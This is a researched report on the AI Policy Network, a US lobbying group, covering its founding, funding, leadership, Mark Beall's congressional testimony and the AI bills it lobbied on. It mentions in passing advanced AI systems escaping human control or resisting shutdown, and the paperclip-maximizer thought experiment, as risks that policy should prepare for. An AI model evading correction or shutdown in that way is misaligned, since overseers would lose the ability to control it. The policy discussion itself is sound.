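# The AI Policy Network: its founding, leadership, mission and claim to be bipartisan

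## How the AI Policy Network was founded and how it is funded

The AI Policy Network (AIPN) is an American nonprofit that lobbies the federal government to prepare for highly advanced artificial intelligence. It works mainly in Congress, where it seeks support from both parties for what it calls AGI preparedness, which includes security rules for data centres and transparency requirements for AI developers. Its executive director is Daniel Colson, an entrepreneur who also runs the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a charity that polls Americans about AI. The two organisations share several senior staff but have different legal forms and separate budgets.

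Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than the best people at nearly everything, which is further off. Some writers in Washington now use a lower threshold. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, a November 2026 statement from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond applied the term to persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions" and may soon do so in every cognitive domain. AIPN most wants to prevent loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down advanced AI systems. In *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, a 2025 fundraising appeal, Jeffrey Starr wrote that this emphasis and the group's access to influential members of Congress set it apart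 from other AI lobbies. Starr is AIPN's chief operating officer and raises its money, so this is the group's own view of itself.

### The founding date

Accounts of AIPN usually give 2024 as its founding year, a plausible date but an inferred one. AIPN's lobbying papers list an address in Dover, Delaware, and a name ending in "Inc.", which suggest a Delaware corporation but don't show when it was formed. Starr's appeal gives no founding date either. A Delaware certificate of incorporation would settle when the legal body was formed, and a letter from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) or a first Form 990, the annual return that most tax-exempt organisations file, would narrow the range.

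The date of AIPN's first lobbying registration is much more certain. The registration took effect with Congress on 15 April 2025. Skyline Capitol's *Lobbying Registration* (2025), which lists AIPN as a client of that outside firm, has the same effective date and was signed on 21 April. Registration is a poor guide to an organisation's age, though, because federal law requires it only once lobbying reaches a certain level. A group can raise money, hire people and meet legislators for some time before that.

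AIPN seems to have done so. Starr wrote that "over the past year" the group had held more than two dozen private events with key members of Congress, most of them dinners lasting one to three hours. The appeal asked for money to cover the rest of 2025, so it was probably written in the second half of that year, and the year it describes probably began in the second half of 2024. This is the best evidence for the usual date, but Colson's polling charity was already in contact with lawmakers, and some of the early dinners could have taken place before AIPN existed as a separate legal body.

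Staff numbers are a second, weaker hint. Go Fractional's *The AI Policy Network*, an automatically generated company profile, lists eight employees in August 2026, five more than two years earlier, which implies three in August 2024. But the profile also implies three in August 2025, while AIPN's own appeal from that year introduced a team of five. The profile's figures are unconfirmed third-party estimates, so they are weak evidence.

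The charity AIPI opened in August 2023 with a press release and a national poll. The release said the institute would build relationships with lawmakers itself and did not mention a lobbying partner. AIPN therefore most likely began between August 2023 and April 2025, and 2024 is a reasonable single guess. Its public launch is even harder to date, because AIPN's earliest event with a firm date is its registration.

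### Colson and the polling charity

The claim that Colson founded AIPN rests on the website of the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which he runs and which lists him as founder and executive director of both organisations. Starr's appeal describes him as the founder of AIPI but only as the leader of AIPN. Neither source names another founder of AIPN.

Colson came to AI policy from business. According to the biography in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, Colson co-founded Reserve, which offers financial services in places with high inflation and weak banking, and CampusPA, a personal-assistant company. AIPI later added, in an appeal on the fundraising site Manifund, that Reserve's backers included OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman and the investor Peter Thiel. The launch biography says that Colson also researched sociology, history,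 military theory and catastrophic risk alongside this work, including helping Samo Burja with the manuscript of *Great Founder Theory*. It mentions no earlier job in Congress or a federal agency. The release describes AIPI as "founded by" Colson in one passage but calls Colson a "co-founder" in another, and it identifies no partner.

The same document helps explain why a pollster would want a lobbying group. AIPI had commissioned YouGov to survey 1,001 voters between 18 and 21 July 2023. The survey found that 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up. It also found that 76% thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, including 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. AIPI was already committed to regulation when it commissioned the survey, which is a reason for some caution about the size of these majorities. Still, the similar results for Democrats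 and Republicans suggested that public opinion could be used to lobby both parties. AIPI wrote that its mission was to channel public feeling about AI and "pressure lawmakers to take action".

It also noted that voters favoured a slowdown but cared less about AI than about other political issues, because its effects so far had been moderate. A member of Congress can agree with a majority of voters and still do nothing if few of them will base their vote on the issue. Persuading such a member to act takes more direct work, which eventually means asking for support on a particular bill. This is lobbying, which American charities may do only to a limited extent. Neither of the two Manifund appeals gives Colson's reasons for adding a second organisation, but this limit is the most likely reason.

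### A lobbying group beside a charity

Under federal tax law, AIPN is a 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation and may lobby without the limits that apply to charities. AIPI describes itself as a 501(c)(3) charity, which may freely educate lawmakers and publish research but must keep lobbying to a small part of its work.

Donors can generally deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income, but gifts to a social welfare organisation bring no charitable deduction, according to the notice on ProPublica's *American Policy Center Inc*, an entry for an unrelated group of that type. Foundations and donor-advised funds, which hold money already set aside for charitable use, also find it much simpler to support a charity. Money for lobbying is therefore harder to raise, and a founder who wants to do both charitable work and lobbying has good reason to keep their finances separate.

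AIPN and AIPI have nearly identical purposes. Their appeals on Manifund share whole sentences, including the statement that much of their focus is on reducing the risk of humanity losing control to advanced AI. Both list educating federal lawmakers as their first method. AIPN then lists lobbying for policy guardrails, while AIPI lists work with the media, followed by opinion polls.

Starr wrote that AIPI provides "support for AIPN's efforts" without specifying what kind. It could be polling, which is useful to a lobbyist, and Starr credited AIPI's surveys with getting policymakers to take AI risk more seriously. Cash seems less likely, at least in 2025, because Starr also reported that all of AIPN's revenue over the previous twelve months had come from individual donors. Colson, Starr and Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who leads AIPN's dealings with government, all hold senior posts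 at both organisations. AIPN's appeal cited a briefing by Beall to House Democrats as an example of its access, and AIPI's appeal cited his testimony to Congress as an example of its impact. Outsiders cannot tell how the three divide their time between the organisations, or which budget paid for a given meeting.

### AIPN's money

The 2025 appeal is the fullest account of AIPN's finances. Starr said the group needed $1.17 million for the calendar year. It had received $629,000 over the previous twelve months and held pledges for another $125,000, which Starr said left a gap of $412,000. Roughly 65% of the money would go to core staff and about 20% to outside lobbying firms. The rest would cover legal work, travel, finance and small offices in Washington and the San Francisco Bay Area. Starr warned that without new funds, AIPN would have to cut back its activities substantially.

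The appeal sought $100,000 through Manifund and raised all of it from one person, Jesse Richardson, who commented that the political side of AI safety was "generally undervalued and underfunded". That closed about a quarter of the gap. AIPN evidently found enough money to keep operating, since Starr signed the AI Policy Network's *Lobbying Report* (2026) on 15 July 2026. How much it raised in the rest of 2025, and from whom, is not public.

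Lobbying disclosures give a partial outside check on these figures. Legis1, a site that follows congressional affairs, reported that AIPN had declared $124,000 of in-house lobbying expenses for the third quarter of 2025 and $264,000 for the year to that point. Legis1 added $85,000 declared by Skyline Capitol, for a total of $349,000. That total may count the $85,000 twice, because an organisation's own report normally includes what it pays to outside firms. A later tally, Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*, puts Skyline's declared income from AIPN at $130,000 across four filings. All these sums are consistent with a budget of about a million dollars. They fall well short of it partly because the law counts only lobbying, not fundraising, administration or general education.

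AIPN is small by Washington standards. *Generative Influence*, a study of disclosure data by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Go Fractional's estimate of eight staff in August 2026 suggests that AIPN has grown since its appeal, though headcount is a poor guide to income. There is no public 2026 budget for AIPN to compare with the 2025 figures.

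### AIPI's money

AIPI, the charity, is the larger of the two organisations and has said more about its finances. In its Manifund appeal, it gave a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026, more than triple the $1.12 million it spent in 2025. It held about $1.8 million at the time of writing, so meeting the budget depended on further fundraising. About 55% of the budget was for core staff and 25% for polling, research and events. None of this money is AIPN's, so treating the $3.87 million as a lobbying budget would greatly overstate what Colson's organisations spend on lobbying.

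Most of AIPI's known income has come from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The grants went through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which evaluates applications for donors concerned with humanity's long-term survival. SFF lists two grants to AIPI in 2024, of $142,000 and $300,000, and one of $1,635,000 in 2025.

The last of these came from an unusual procedure, described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Twelve evaluators each estimated how much good an additional dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn then decided how much to defer to each evaluator, software turned these judgements into grant amounts, and Tallinn could make final adjustments. AIPI's recommendation was the second largest on the published list, after that of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It included $200,000 that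 AIPI had received before the round finished.

AIPI reported receiving "approximately $2.3M" from SFF over twelve months, but the two grants it itemised, $200,000 and $1.435 million, total $1.635 million, which matches SFF's list. The larger figure may include gifts from individuals, which AIPI mentioned separately in the same sentence. The itemised total is safer to use.

SFF named The Hack Foundation as the receiving charity for all three grants. This usually means fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity accepts and administers money for a project that lacks its own tax exemption. If AIPI had a fiscal sponsor in 2024 and 2025, its finances for those years would be included in the sponsor's tax returns and difficult to pick out. As of November 2026, the fund's list of 2026 grants did not include AIPI.

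AIPN does not appear on SFF's list for 2024, 2025 or 2026, though the fund does support some advocacy bodies. In 2025 it recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of another AI safety charity. AIPN's absence is consistent with Starr's statement that its income came from individuals.

### Donors who are not public

Apart from Richardson, the individuals who fund AIPN are unknown, and the law does not require the group to name them. Opponents of AI regulation can also keep their donors private. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of a pro-industry political fund, can run advertising campaigns without disclosing who paid for them.

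Lobbying forms give little information about AIPN's funders. They require the name of any outside entity that contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter to the registrant's lobbying, but only if that entity also takes part in the lobbying or largely supervises or controls it. Skyline Capitol listed no such entity when it registered to lobby for AIPN in April 2025, and AIPN added none in its report of July 2026. This is some evidence against a hidden organisation directing the work, but a donor who gave a large sum and left the lobbying to AIPN would not have to be listed.

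## The leadership team and Mark Beall's role

In AIPN's 2025 appeal, Starr introduced five senior staff: himself, Colson, Beall, Daniel Eth and a researcher named Thomas. None of their biographies mentioned a job in Congress. Starr had worked at McKinsey and SAP and had founded and sold a software company. Eth, who has a doctorate in materials science and had researched AI governance at Oxford, oversaw the educational materials. Thomas guided policy and legislative strategy.

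This was almost certainly Thomas Larsen. According to the appeal, Thomas had co-written *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, and Larsen is the only Thomas among its five authors. The appeal also described Thomas as a co-founder of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that named Larsen as chief executive when it introduced itself. The group openly told policymakers that it feared human extinction. It argued that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years.

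Four of the five also appear on the staff list in AIPI's later Manifund appeal for 2026 funding. The table compares the two lists.

| Person | Role at AIPN (2025 list) | Role at AIPI (2026 list) |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Colson | Executive Director | Executive Director |
| Mark Beall | President of Government Affairs | President |
| Daniel Eth | Senior Research Fellow and Director of Content | Director of Strategy |
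| Jeffrey Starr | Chief Operating Officer and Director of Development | Chief Operating Officer and Director of Development |
| Thomas (probably Larsen) | Policy and legislative strategy | Not on the list |
| Peter Wildeford | Not on the list | Head of Policy |
| Min Goodman-Cheng | Not on the list | Director of Communications |
| Philip Wieczorek | Not on the list | Associate |

Wildeford is a forecaster of prize-winning standard who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Goodman-Cheng spent five years on Capitol Hill, most recently as communications director for the Senate banking committee. Both may also do some work for AIPN, since many of their colleagues hold two posts, but AIPI's list doesn't show that they do. Larsen isn't on the list, but he may still be at AIPN, because the list covers only the charity. AIPN's team in late 2026 is therefore less certain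 than AIPI's.

### Beall's career in defence and technology

Beall has the most government experience on the team, all of it in the executive branch. *Mark Beall*, a profile by the venture capital firm BootstrapLabs, dates from his time at the Pentagon and describes his work there. He worked for the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy on the Middle East and South Asia, homeland defence, security cooperation and counterterrorism. He then became chief of strategic engagement and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Defense Department created to speed up its use of AI. He ran the centre's policy, strategy and communications, and its relations with other agencies, foreign governments, companies and universities. By then he had also founded the Burke-Paine Society, a small educational charity that promotes civics and conversation across party lines.

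Later biographies give the JAIC job other titles. Starr called Beall the "inaugural Pentagon AI Policy Director", while *Mark Beall*, a profile from the Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank, gives his title as "inaugural Director of AI Strategy and Policy". These are probably the same post, but the JAIC was one centre in a very large department, so Starr's title could suggest more authority than the job carried. None of the biographies gives dates for the job. Beall must have held it at some point between 2018, when the centre was created, and 2022, when the department merged it into a larger office.

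AIPI's biography adds that Beall advised seven secretaries of defense on national security, which could mean anything from briefing them personally to contributing to staff papers. He also led a cloud computing programme for the defence industry at Amazon Web Services and advised a group called the American Security Fund. No dates are published for the Amazon role either. By January 2024 he was chief executive of Gladstone AI, a consulting firm he had co-founded.

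### The Gladstone report and its critics

Gladstone is best known for a report on the dangers of advanced AI that Beall wrote with Jeremie and Edouard Harris. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation commissioned it in October 2022 for $250,000, and Gladstone released it on 11 March 2024. The firm said it spent a year on the research and spoke to more than 200 people, including government employees, outside experts and staff at leading AI companies. The report proposed a new federal AI agency, legal limits on the computing power used to train a model, and tighter controls on AI chips. It also suggested that the government consider banning the open release of powerful models. It carried a notice that its contents did not represent the State Department's views.

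The technology news site VentureBeat reported the next day that the reaction online was partly hostile. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, pointed out that Edouard Harris had once called the "paperclip maximizer" a "very deep and interesting question". In that thought experiment, an AI with the trivial goal of making paperclips destroys everything else in pursuit of it. Weiss-Blatt's point is relevant to whether the firm came to the subject with an open mind, but it is not evidence of a mistake in the report.

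William Falcon, who runs the AI development company Lightning AI, called the idea that open-source AI could cause human extinction "very silly" and thought closed systems were more likely to cause it, if any did. He was responding to *TIME* magazine's account of the report. Lightning AI builds open-source software, so it stood to lose from a ban.

The complaint about method is more serious. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment directly but endorsed a social media post that apparently criticised Gladstone's survey of AI insiders as unscientific. One person replied that a Twitter poll would be more representative. Conversations with 200 chosen people can show what some insiders fear and why, but not how common those fears are or how likely the feared events are. The report's proposals may still be sensible, but they need support from other evidence.

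Jeremie Harris replied to questions about the firm's independence, but not to the objection about method. He told VentureBeat that the State Department had wanted "a neutral source of expert technical analysis", that government security agencies often commission such work, and that Gladstone had taken no outside funding. His reply addresses the suspicion that a donor had bought the conclusions, but not Weiss-Blatt's concern about the authors' existing beliefs.

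Beall's later biographies do not mention any of this criticism. Starr called the report "influential", AIPI called it a "landmark", and *Mark Beall, Jr*, a profile from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), called it "seminal". None gives an example of its influence. The report is good evidence that Beall was working on catastrophic AI risk, with a government client, well before he joined AIPN, but weaker evidence that experts accepted his analysis.

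### The super PAC

Beall had already left Gladstone when the report came out. On the same day, he launched Americans for AI Safety, which he described as "to our knowledge, the first AI safety Super PAC". A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Beall said the group had secured its first funding, would raise millions of dollars within months and would run a national campaign to educate voters about AI.

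Beall's co-founder was Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant who had worked with the early Tea Party movement. Beall nonetheless called the committee bipartisan, and pointed to the coalitions Steinhauser had built on education and criminal justice. Beall had also begun to discuss AI in national security terms, writing in January 2024 that safeguards were urgent "before we get an AI 9/11".

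The shared launch date raised doubts about how separate the report and the campaign were. Harris said that Beall ran the super PAC independently and that Gladstone had no part in the timing. Beall connected the two when he praised Gladstone's paper and added that "now, the real work begins", meaning getting a first law through Congress. It is not improper for an author to campaign for a report's conclusions, but Beall's campaigning makes it harder to present his part in the report as neutral analysis.

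It is unclear what became of Americans for AI Safety. Its reports to the Federal Election Commission would show how much it raised and whether it closed, but AIPN's and AIPI's biographies of Beall do not mention it. By January 2026, Steinhauser was leading another advocacy group, The Alliance for Secure AI Action, which filed its own *Lobbying Report*. The founders evidently moved on to other organisations, and there is little public record of the promised national campaign.

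### Leading government affairs at AIPN

Beall joined AIPN between the super PAC's launch in March 2024 and June 2025, when he testified to a House committee as its President of Government Affairs. He has the same title in the AI Policy Network's *Vice President of Government Affairs* (2025), a job advertisement dated 30 July. He probably still holds the post, since AIPI's 2026 list includes him and there is no public report that he has left AIPN. The Institute for Security and Technology calls him "President of the AI Policy Network", which may be shorthand or a change of title.

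Government affairs is the usual Washington term for an organisation's dealings with officials. Beall's work includes meeting and briefing officials, testifying, and making AIPN's case in the media. After he briefed House Democrats on superintelligence, Representative Ted Lieu, the vice chair of their caucus, reposted his message about the event. The repost is some evidence that the briefing was well received, but not that it affected any votes. Beall has co-written an opinion article for the *New York Post* calling for guardrails on superintelligence. He also appears on television. For example, he commented on a plan for a single national AI policy in Fox's *White House lays out new A.I. framework*.

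Much of the remaining work is management. The AI Policy Network advertised for a vice president to "co-lead our lobbying and advocacy strategy" with Beall and manage its daily execution. The vice president would also maintain relations with five kinds of committee in each chamber, from Armed Services to Appropriations, turn AIPN's research into draft bills and amendments, prepare colleagues to testify, and help manage consultants. These duties suggest what Beall was handling, or leaving undone, without a vice president. AIPN wanted at least eight years' experience in federal lobbying, government affairs or a senior congressional job, which its existing team largely lacked.

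The advertised salary was $190,000 to $260,000, between a quarter and a third of the roughly $760,000 that AIPN's 2025 budget left for core staff. Either AIPN expected to grow quickly or it meant to share the cost with AIPI. It is unclear whether anyone took the job.

In the meantime, AIPN hired outside help with experience in Congress. Starr wrote that the Vogel Group, a Washington lobbying firm, advised on political and legislative strategy, made introductions in Congress and helped manage AIPN's other lobbying contracts. AIPN also retained a law firm, PEM Law, for compliance and contracts, and GRF CPA & Advisors for its accounts and tax filings. Beall therefore directs a programme in which contractors do a good deal of the lobbying.

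### Beall's absence from the lobbying reports

Beall is not among the six lobbyists named in AIPN's *Lobbying Report* for the first quarter of 2026 or the seven named in its *Lobbying Report* for the second. The second list is the same as the first except that it adds Anderson Ferguson, a former member of Congress. Both forms have a space for lobbyists who have stopped working for the client, which AIPN left blank.

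Someone can lead a lobbying group's work with Congress without meeting the legal definition of a lobbyist, which is narrower than the everyday one. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a person is a lobbyist only if a client pays them for services that include more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying activities take up at least 20% of the time they work for that client over a three-month period.

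A lobbying contact is a communication on a client's behalf with a member of Congress, a congressional employee or a senior executive branch official about matters such as legislation, regulation or federal policy. Lobbying activities include these contacts and the planning, research and coordination that support them. The act does not count several kinds of communication as contacts, including testimony to a committee, articles and broadcasts for the public, and answers to an official's request for specific information.

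Some of Beall's best-known work, including his testimony and television interviews, therefore does not count as lobbying contact. Asking a senator over dinner to support a bill would count. A general briefing on superintelligence is harder to classify, because it might not concern any particular law or policy. Time spent planning AIPN's lobbying would usually count towards the 20%, and the job advertisement suggests that Beall does a fair amount of this. His hours at AIPI would not lower the percentage, since the test covers only work for the client in question.

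The names on AIPN's reports also do not reliably show who is on its staff. Vogel Group's *Shaun Taylor* identifies Taylor, one of the seven, as a director at that firm, and Congress.wiki links three more, Chris Stewart, Clay White and Liam Anderson, to Skyline Capitol. At least four of the seven therefore appear to be outside lobbyists, who are normally listed in their own firms' reports rather than the client's. The forms do not give employers for Ferguson, Ethan Saxon or Carrie Adams.

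Beall may have fallen below the 20% threshold in both quarters or made too few contacts that met the legal definition, or AIPN may have left him out by mistake. The reports give no reason to prefer any of these explanations, and they are not evidence that AIPN broke the law. They cover only the first half of 2026, so AIPN could have listed him in 2025. Settling the matter would require AIPN's earlier filings and a record of how Beall spends his time.

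## What the group wants from Washington, and the case against it

AIPN describes its mission differently to donors and to the government. In the 2025 appeal, Starr told donors that the group wants federal policy to prepare the country for AI systems "on the path to AGI and beyond". Starr warned that without federal guardrails, humanity would be more likely to lose control of its future to these systems. In the federal lobbying register, AIPN calls itself a nonpartisan organisation "dedicated to preparing USGOV for powerful AI systems" and does not mention AGI or loss of control.

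This looks like a difference of emphasis rather than an attempt to hide anything, because the register entry is a single line and AIPN is more open in its quarterly reports. Its *Lobbying Report* for the second quarter of 2026 lists "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" as a subject of its lobbying on defence, trade and science.

Both descriptions are about preparing for AGI, which suggests that it is coming and that the government should be ready. This is more moderate than trying to stop it. Beall, who most often makes AIPN's case in public, has sometimes gone further.

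### Beall's two races

Beall gave the fullest public argument for AIPN's programme on 25 June 2025, in testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The transcript is titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

Beall told the committee that the United States is in two races with China. In the first, the two countries compete for commercial, military and diplomatic advantage, with AI as a new tool. The second is toward superintelligence, and Beall described it as "humanity against time" because people may lose control of such systems whichever country builds them. Winning the first race gives a country power over its rival, but building superintelligence first could be a disaster for the winner too. A policy that makes sense in one race may therefore be reckless in the other.

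Beall supported the claim that the second race is dangerous mainly with warnings from Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners, and with reports that leading AI developers were buying remote bunkers. These show that some well-informed people are worried, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

Beall then set out a programme under three verbs:

- **Protect** means keeping American chips and models out of Chinese hands. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth some $2 billion, into China in the previous year.
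- **Promote** means spreading American AI at home, among allies and in the armed forces, "through deregulation and acceleration".
- **Prepare** means finding out what advanced systems can do before they become dangerous. Beall asked Congress for a classified programme to test models for loss of control and for use as weapons.

The weak point is the connection between the second and third parts. Companies use the same chips, data centres and research staff in both races, so a policy that speeds up the commercial race probably speeds up the other one too. Testing could give some warning, but Beall didn't say who would stop a model that failed, or under what law.

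### Three versions of the argument

Beall made this argument three times in about four weeks, with milder proposals each time. The first was to technologists who had come to Washington, in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), a talk dated 31 May and published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI. Beall said that the AGI race with China "cannot be won", only survived. Beall called for an AGI treaty and thought the United States probably needed "a grand bargain with the Chinese".

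The talk included other proposals that would be hard to get through Congress. Beall wanted the government to fund alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He also wanted it to set a capability level above which companies could no longer publish a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it. Beall said that nationalising AGI development might become necessary if AGI threatened the constitutional order. He said the country had perhaps 1,000 days to act, a period that would end in early 2028.

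In his written statement to the committee in June, Beall kept the line about survival but said only that "we may need a treaty", and he no longer mentioned nationalisation. He also proposed a narrow dialogue with China about superintelligence, which could lead to a deal if the two countries found ways to verify it.

In the spoken opening, Beall dropped the treaty and the line about survival, and added the request for classified testing. Beall now described the dialogue as something to consider if very powerful and uncontrollable systems appeared imminent. Beall used the word "existential" three times in the written text but never in the spoken opening.

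The written text includes a guide to pronouncing the senior Democrat's name, so Beall evidently meant to read it aloud and changed it late. He most likely did so because of his audience, a committee that Congress created to counter the Chinese government. But the spoken version also asked for something Congress could do. Congress can create and fund a testing programme, whereas negotiating a treaty is the president's job.

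It is harder to tell which version is AIPN's policy. Its filing for the second quarter of 2026 mentions neither a treaty nor nationalisation, so it is safer to treat both as Beall's own ideas. The proposal for dialogue has lasted longer. In April 2026 Beall spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing with two researchers from other organisations, discussing loss of control over AI with Chinese officials, academics and companies. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* that there was a basis for structured talks and that common cause on shared risks was "not a concession", but they did not ask for a treaty.

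Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing that May and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. Beall's trip may have helped in a small way, but there is no evidence that it did.

Earlier talks are a reason for caution. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, wrote that the first official dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress because the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. Carnegie opposed any deal that traded chips for safety promises. Beall's programme would avoid that trade by tightening chip controls during the talks, but China would then have less to gain from an agreement.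 Beall's implied answer is that Chinese leaders would also suffer if a system escaped control.

### The bills AIPN lobbied on

The *Lobbying Report* for April to June 2026 best shows what AIPN asks of Congress in practice. The table groups the report's contents by aim.

| Aim | Bills and funding named in the report |
|---|---|
| Testing and audits | AI Risk Evaluation Act, TEST AI Act, VET AI Act |
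| Whistleblowers | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| Incident reports | AI Incident Reporting Act |
| Chips and export controls | Chip Security Act, Remote Access Security Act, Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, Export Controls Enforcement Act, BIS IT Modernization Act, BIS STRENGTH Act, Overwatch, MATCH Act |
| Defence | Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, AI Guardrails Act of 2026, the annual defence bills |
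| Jobs | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act |
| Federal funding | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, research on AI alignment and control |
| Other | GUARDRAILS Act, CREATE AI Act |

AIPN lobbied on every listed bill but did not necessarily support them all. The law requires lobbyists to name the subject but not the side they took. It is reasonable to guess that AIPN supported most of these bills.

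There is better evidence for two of the chip bills, because Beall backed them at the 2025 hearing. The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips to verify their location, and would require companies to tell the government when they found that chips were not where they should be. Beall called such measures "absolutely instrumental". The Remote Access Security Act would stop Chinese companies from using cloud services to rent time on restricted chips they can't buy. Beall named it as one of two urgent steps, along with deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish.

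The AI Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to the testing programme Beall requested. According to Legis1, the act would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems. The VET AI Act would create guidelines for outside audits.

The funding entry names goals as well as bills, so it also indicates AIPN's position. AIPN wanted Congress to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, and to "codify" it, or establish it in law. At present an administration could close or redirect the centre without asking Congress. As of the 2025 hearing, its tests were voluntary for companies.

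Leaving aside the annual defence and spending bills, eight of the 18 named bills concern chips and export controls. Someone who read only this list might think AIPN was mainly concerned with Chinese access to American technology. Chip controls also have some bearing on loss of control, because they limit who can train the most powerful systems, and they may be easier to pass. Counting bills is a crude measure, since the form does not show how much time AIPN spent on each.

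Legis1 found that AIPN lobbied across eight issue areas in 2025, on subjects including antitrust law and developers' liability for harm. The second-quarter report for 2026 lists four issue areas and mentions neither subject.

### The frontier AI bills of late 2026

AIPN's most recent readily available report covers the period just before Congress turned to broader bills on frontier AI, the most advanced models. On 23 July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require large developers to publish information about their models, accept independent audits, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. It would also replace differing state rules with uniform national standards.

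This is close to the ideal Beall described in 2025 of federal guardrails combined with federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) later compared a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases by requiring approval for each advanced model.

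AIPN has made no known public statement on any of the three. Its report for July to September, due on 20 October, should show whether it lobbied on the original FRONTIER Act, but not which side it took. Its position on the newer versions matters more, because AIPN would have to decide whether it wants strong federal rules even without preemption.

Other groups have been more explicit. A coalition wrote to Senate leaders in September demanding binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent.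 Starr had warned donors in 2025 that without groups like AIPN, nobody would answer industry's arguments.

None of this had become law by early December. Eleven AI bills passed House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

### Would caution let China win?

Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, testified beside Beall before the House Select Committee on the CCP and raised a different concern. The United States could lose to China by carelessly letting it take American technology, he said, but it could also lose by letting fear slow it down. He argued that America's main advantage is its free enterprise system, which too much regulation would weaken. Mahnken also suspected that China was having no comparable debate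 about the risks. If he is right, American caution would not prevent dangerous AI and would only make it more likely that an authoritarian government had the best systems.

Mahnken did not oppose all regulation, and said that leaving everything to the market could also be a mistake. The practical dispute is over how much guardrails would slow the United States compared with China. Beall replied that "relative velocity" mattered more than absolute speed, so the United States could keep its lead by accelerating while holding China back. Beall also cited nuclear power, arguing that lax early oversight may have led to an accident and then to rules so heavy that the country lost much of the industry. By that reasoning, modest rules now could prevent a similar reaction to an AI disaster.

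This is a good reply for the commercial race if export controls work, but Beall's own figure for smuggled chips suggests that many were getting past the controls. The reply is less helpful for the second race, because a country that is far ahead must still decide whether to build something it may be unable to control. Trump took the opposite view in September 2026. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quoted him as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Beall and Trump disagree about whether anyone can win that race, and evidence about American speed would not settle the disagreement.

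Some events of 2026 count against Mahnken's suspicion about China. Kelly and colleagues found people there who were ready to discuss loss of control, and the two governments agreed to talk. But these events show only a willingness to talk, which is much less than a willingness to slow down.

American companies have also become less united in wanting to develop AI quickly. In September, White reported in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged companies to slow frontier development, with support from OpenAI and xAI. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, was dismissive. Firms that would profit from winning the race have less reason than campaigners to exaggerate its dangers, though they may have other motives for wanting a slower pace.

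Moving quickly on AI still has strong support. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) contrasted a coalition that wants to constrain the pace of AI with one that wants to strengthen American leadership and accelerate adoption. Beall's programme offers the first coalition testing, under "prepare", and the second deregulation, under "promote".

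### Should present harms come first?

AIPN tells donors that it focuses on AGI and loss of control instead of what it calls "current harms". Many people think this is the wrong choice because AI systems are already hurting people, and the evidence for that doesn't depend on forecasts. Public Citizen listed chatbots implicated in self-harm and suicide, biased decisions, false information and the first job losses. Legislators can identify the victims of these harms and check whether a remedy works, which they can't do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

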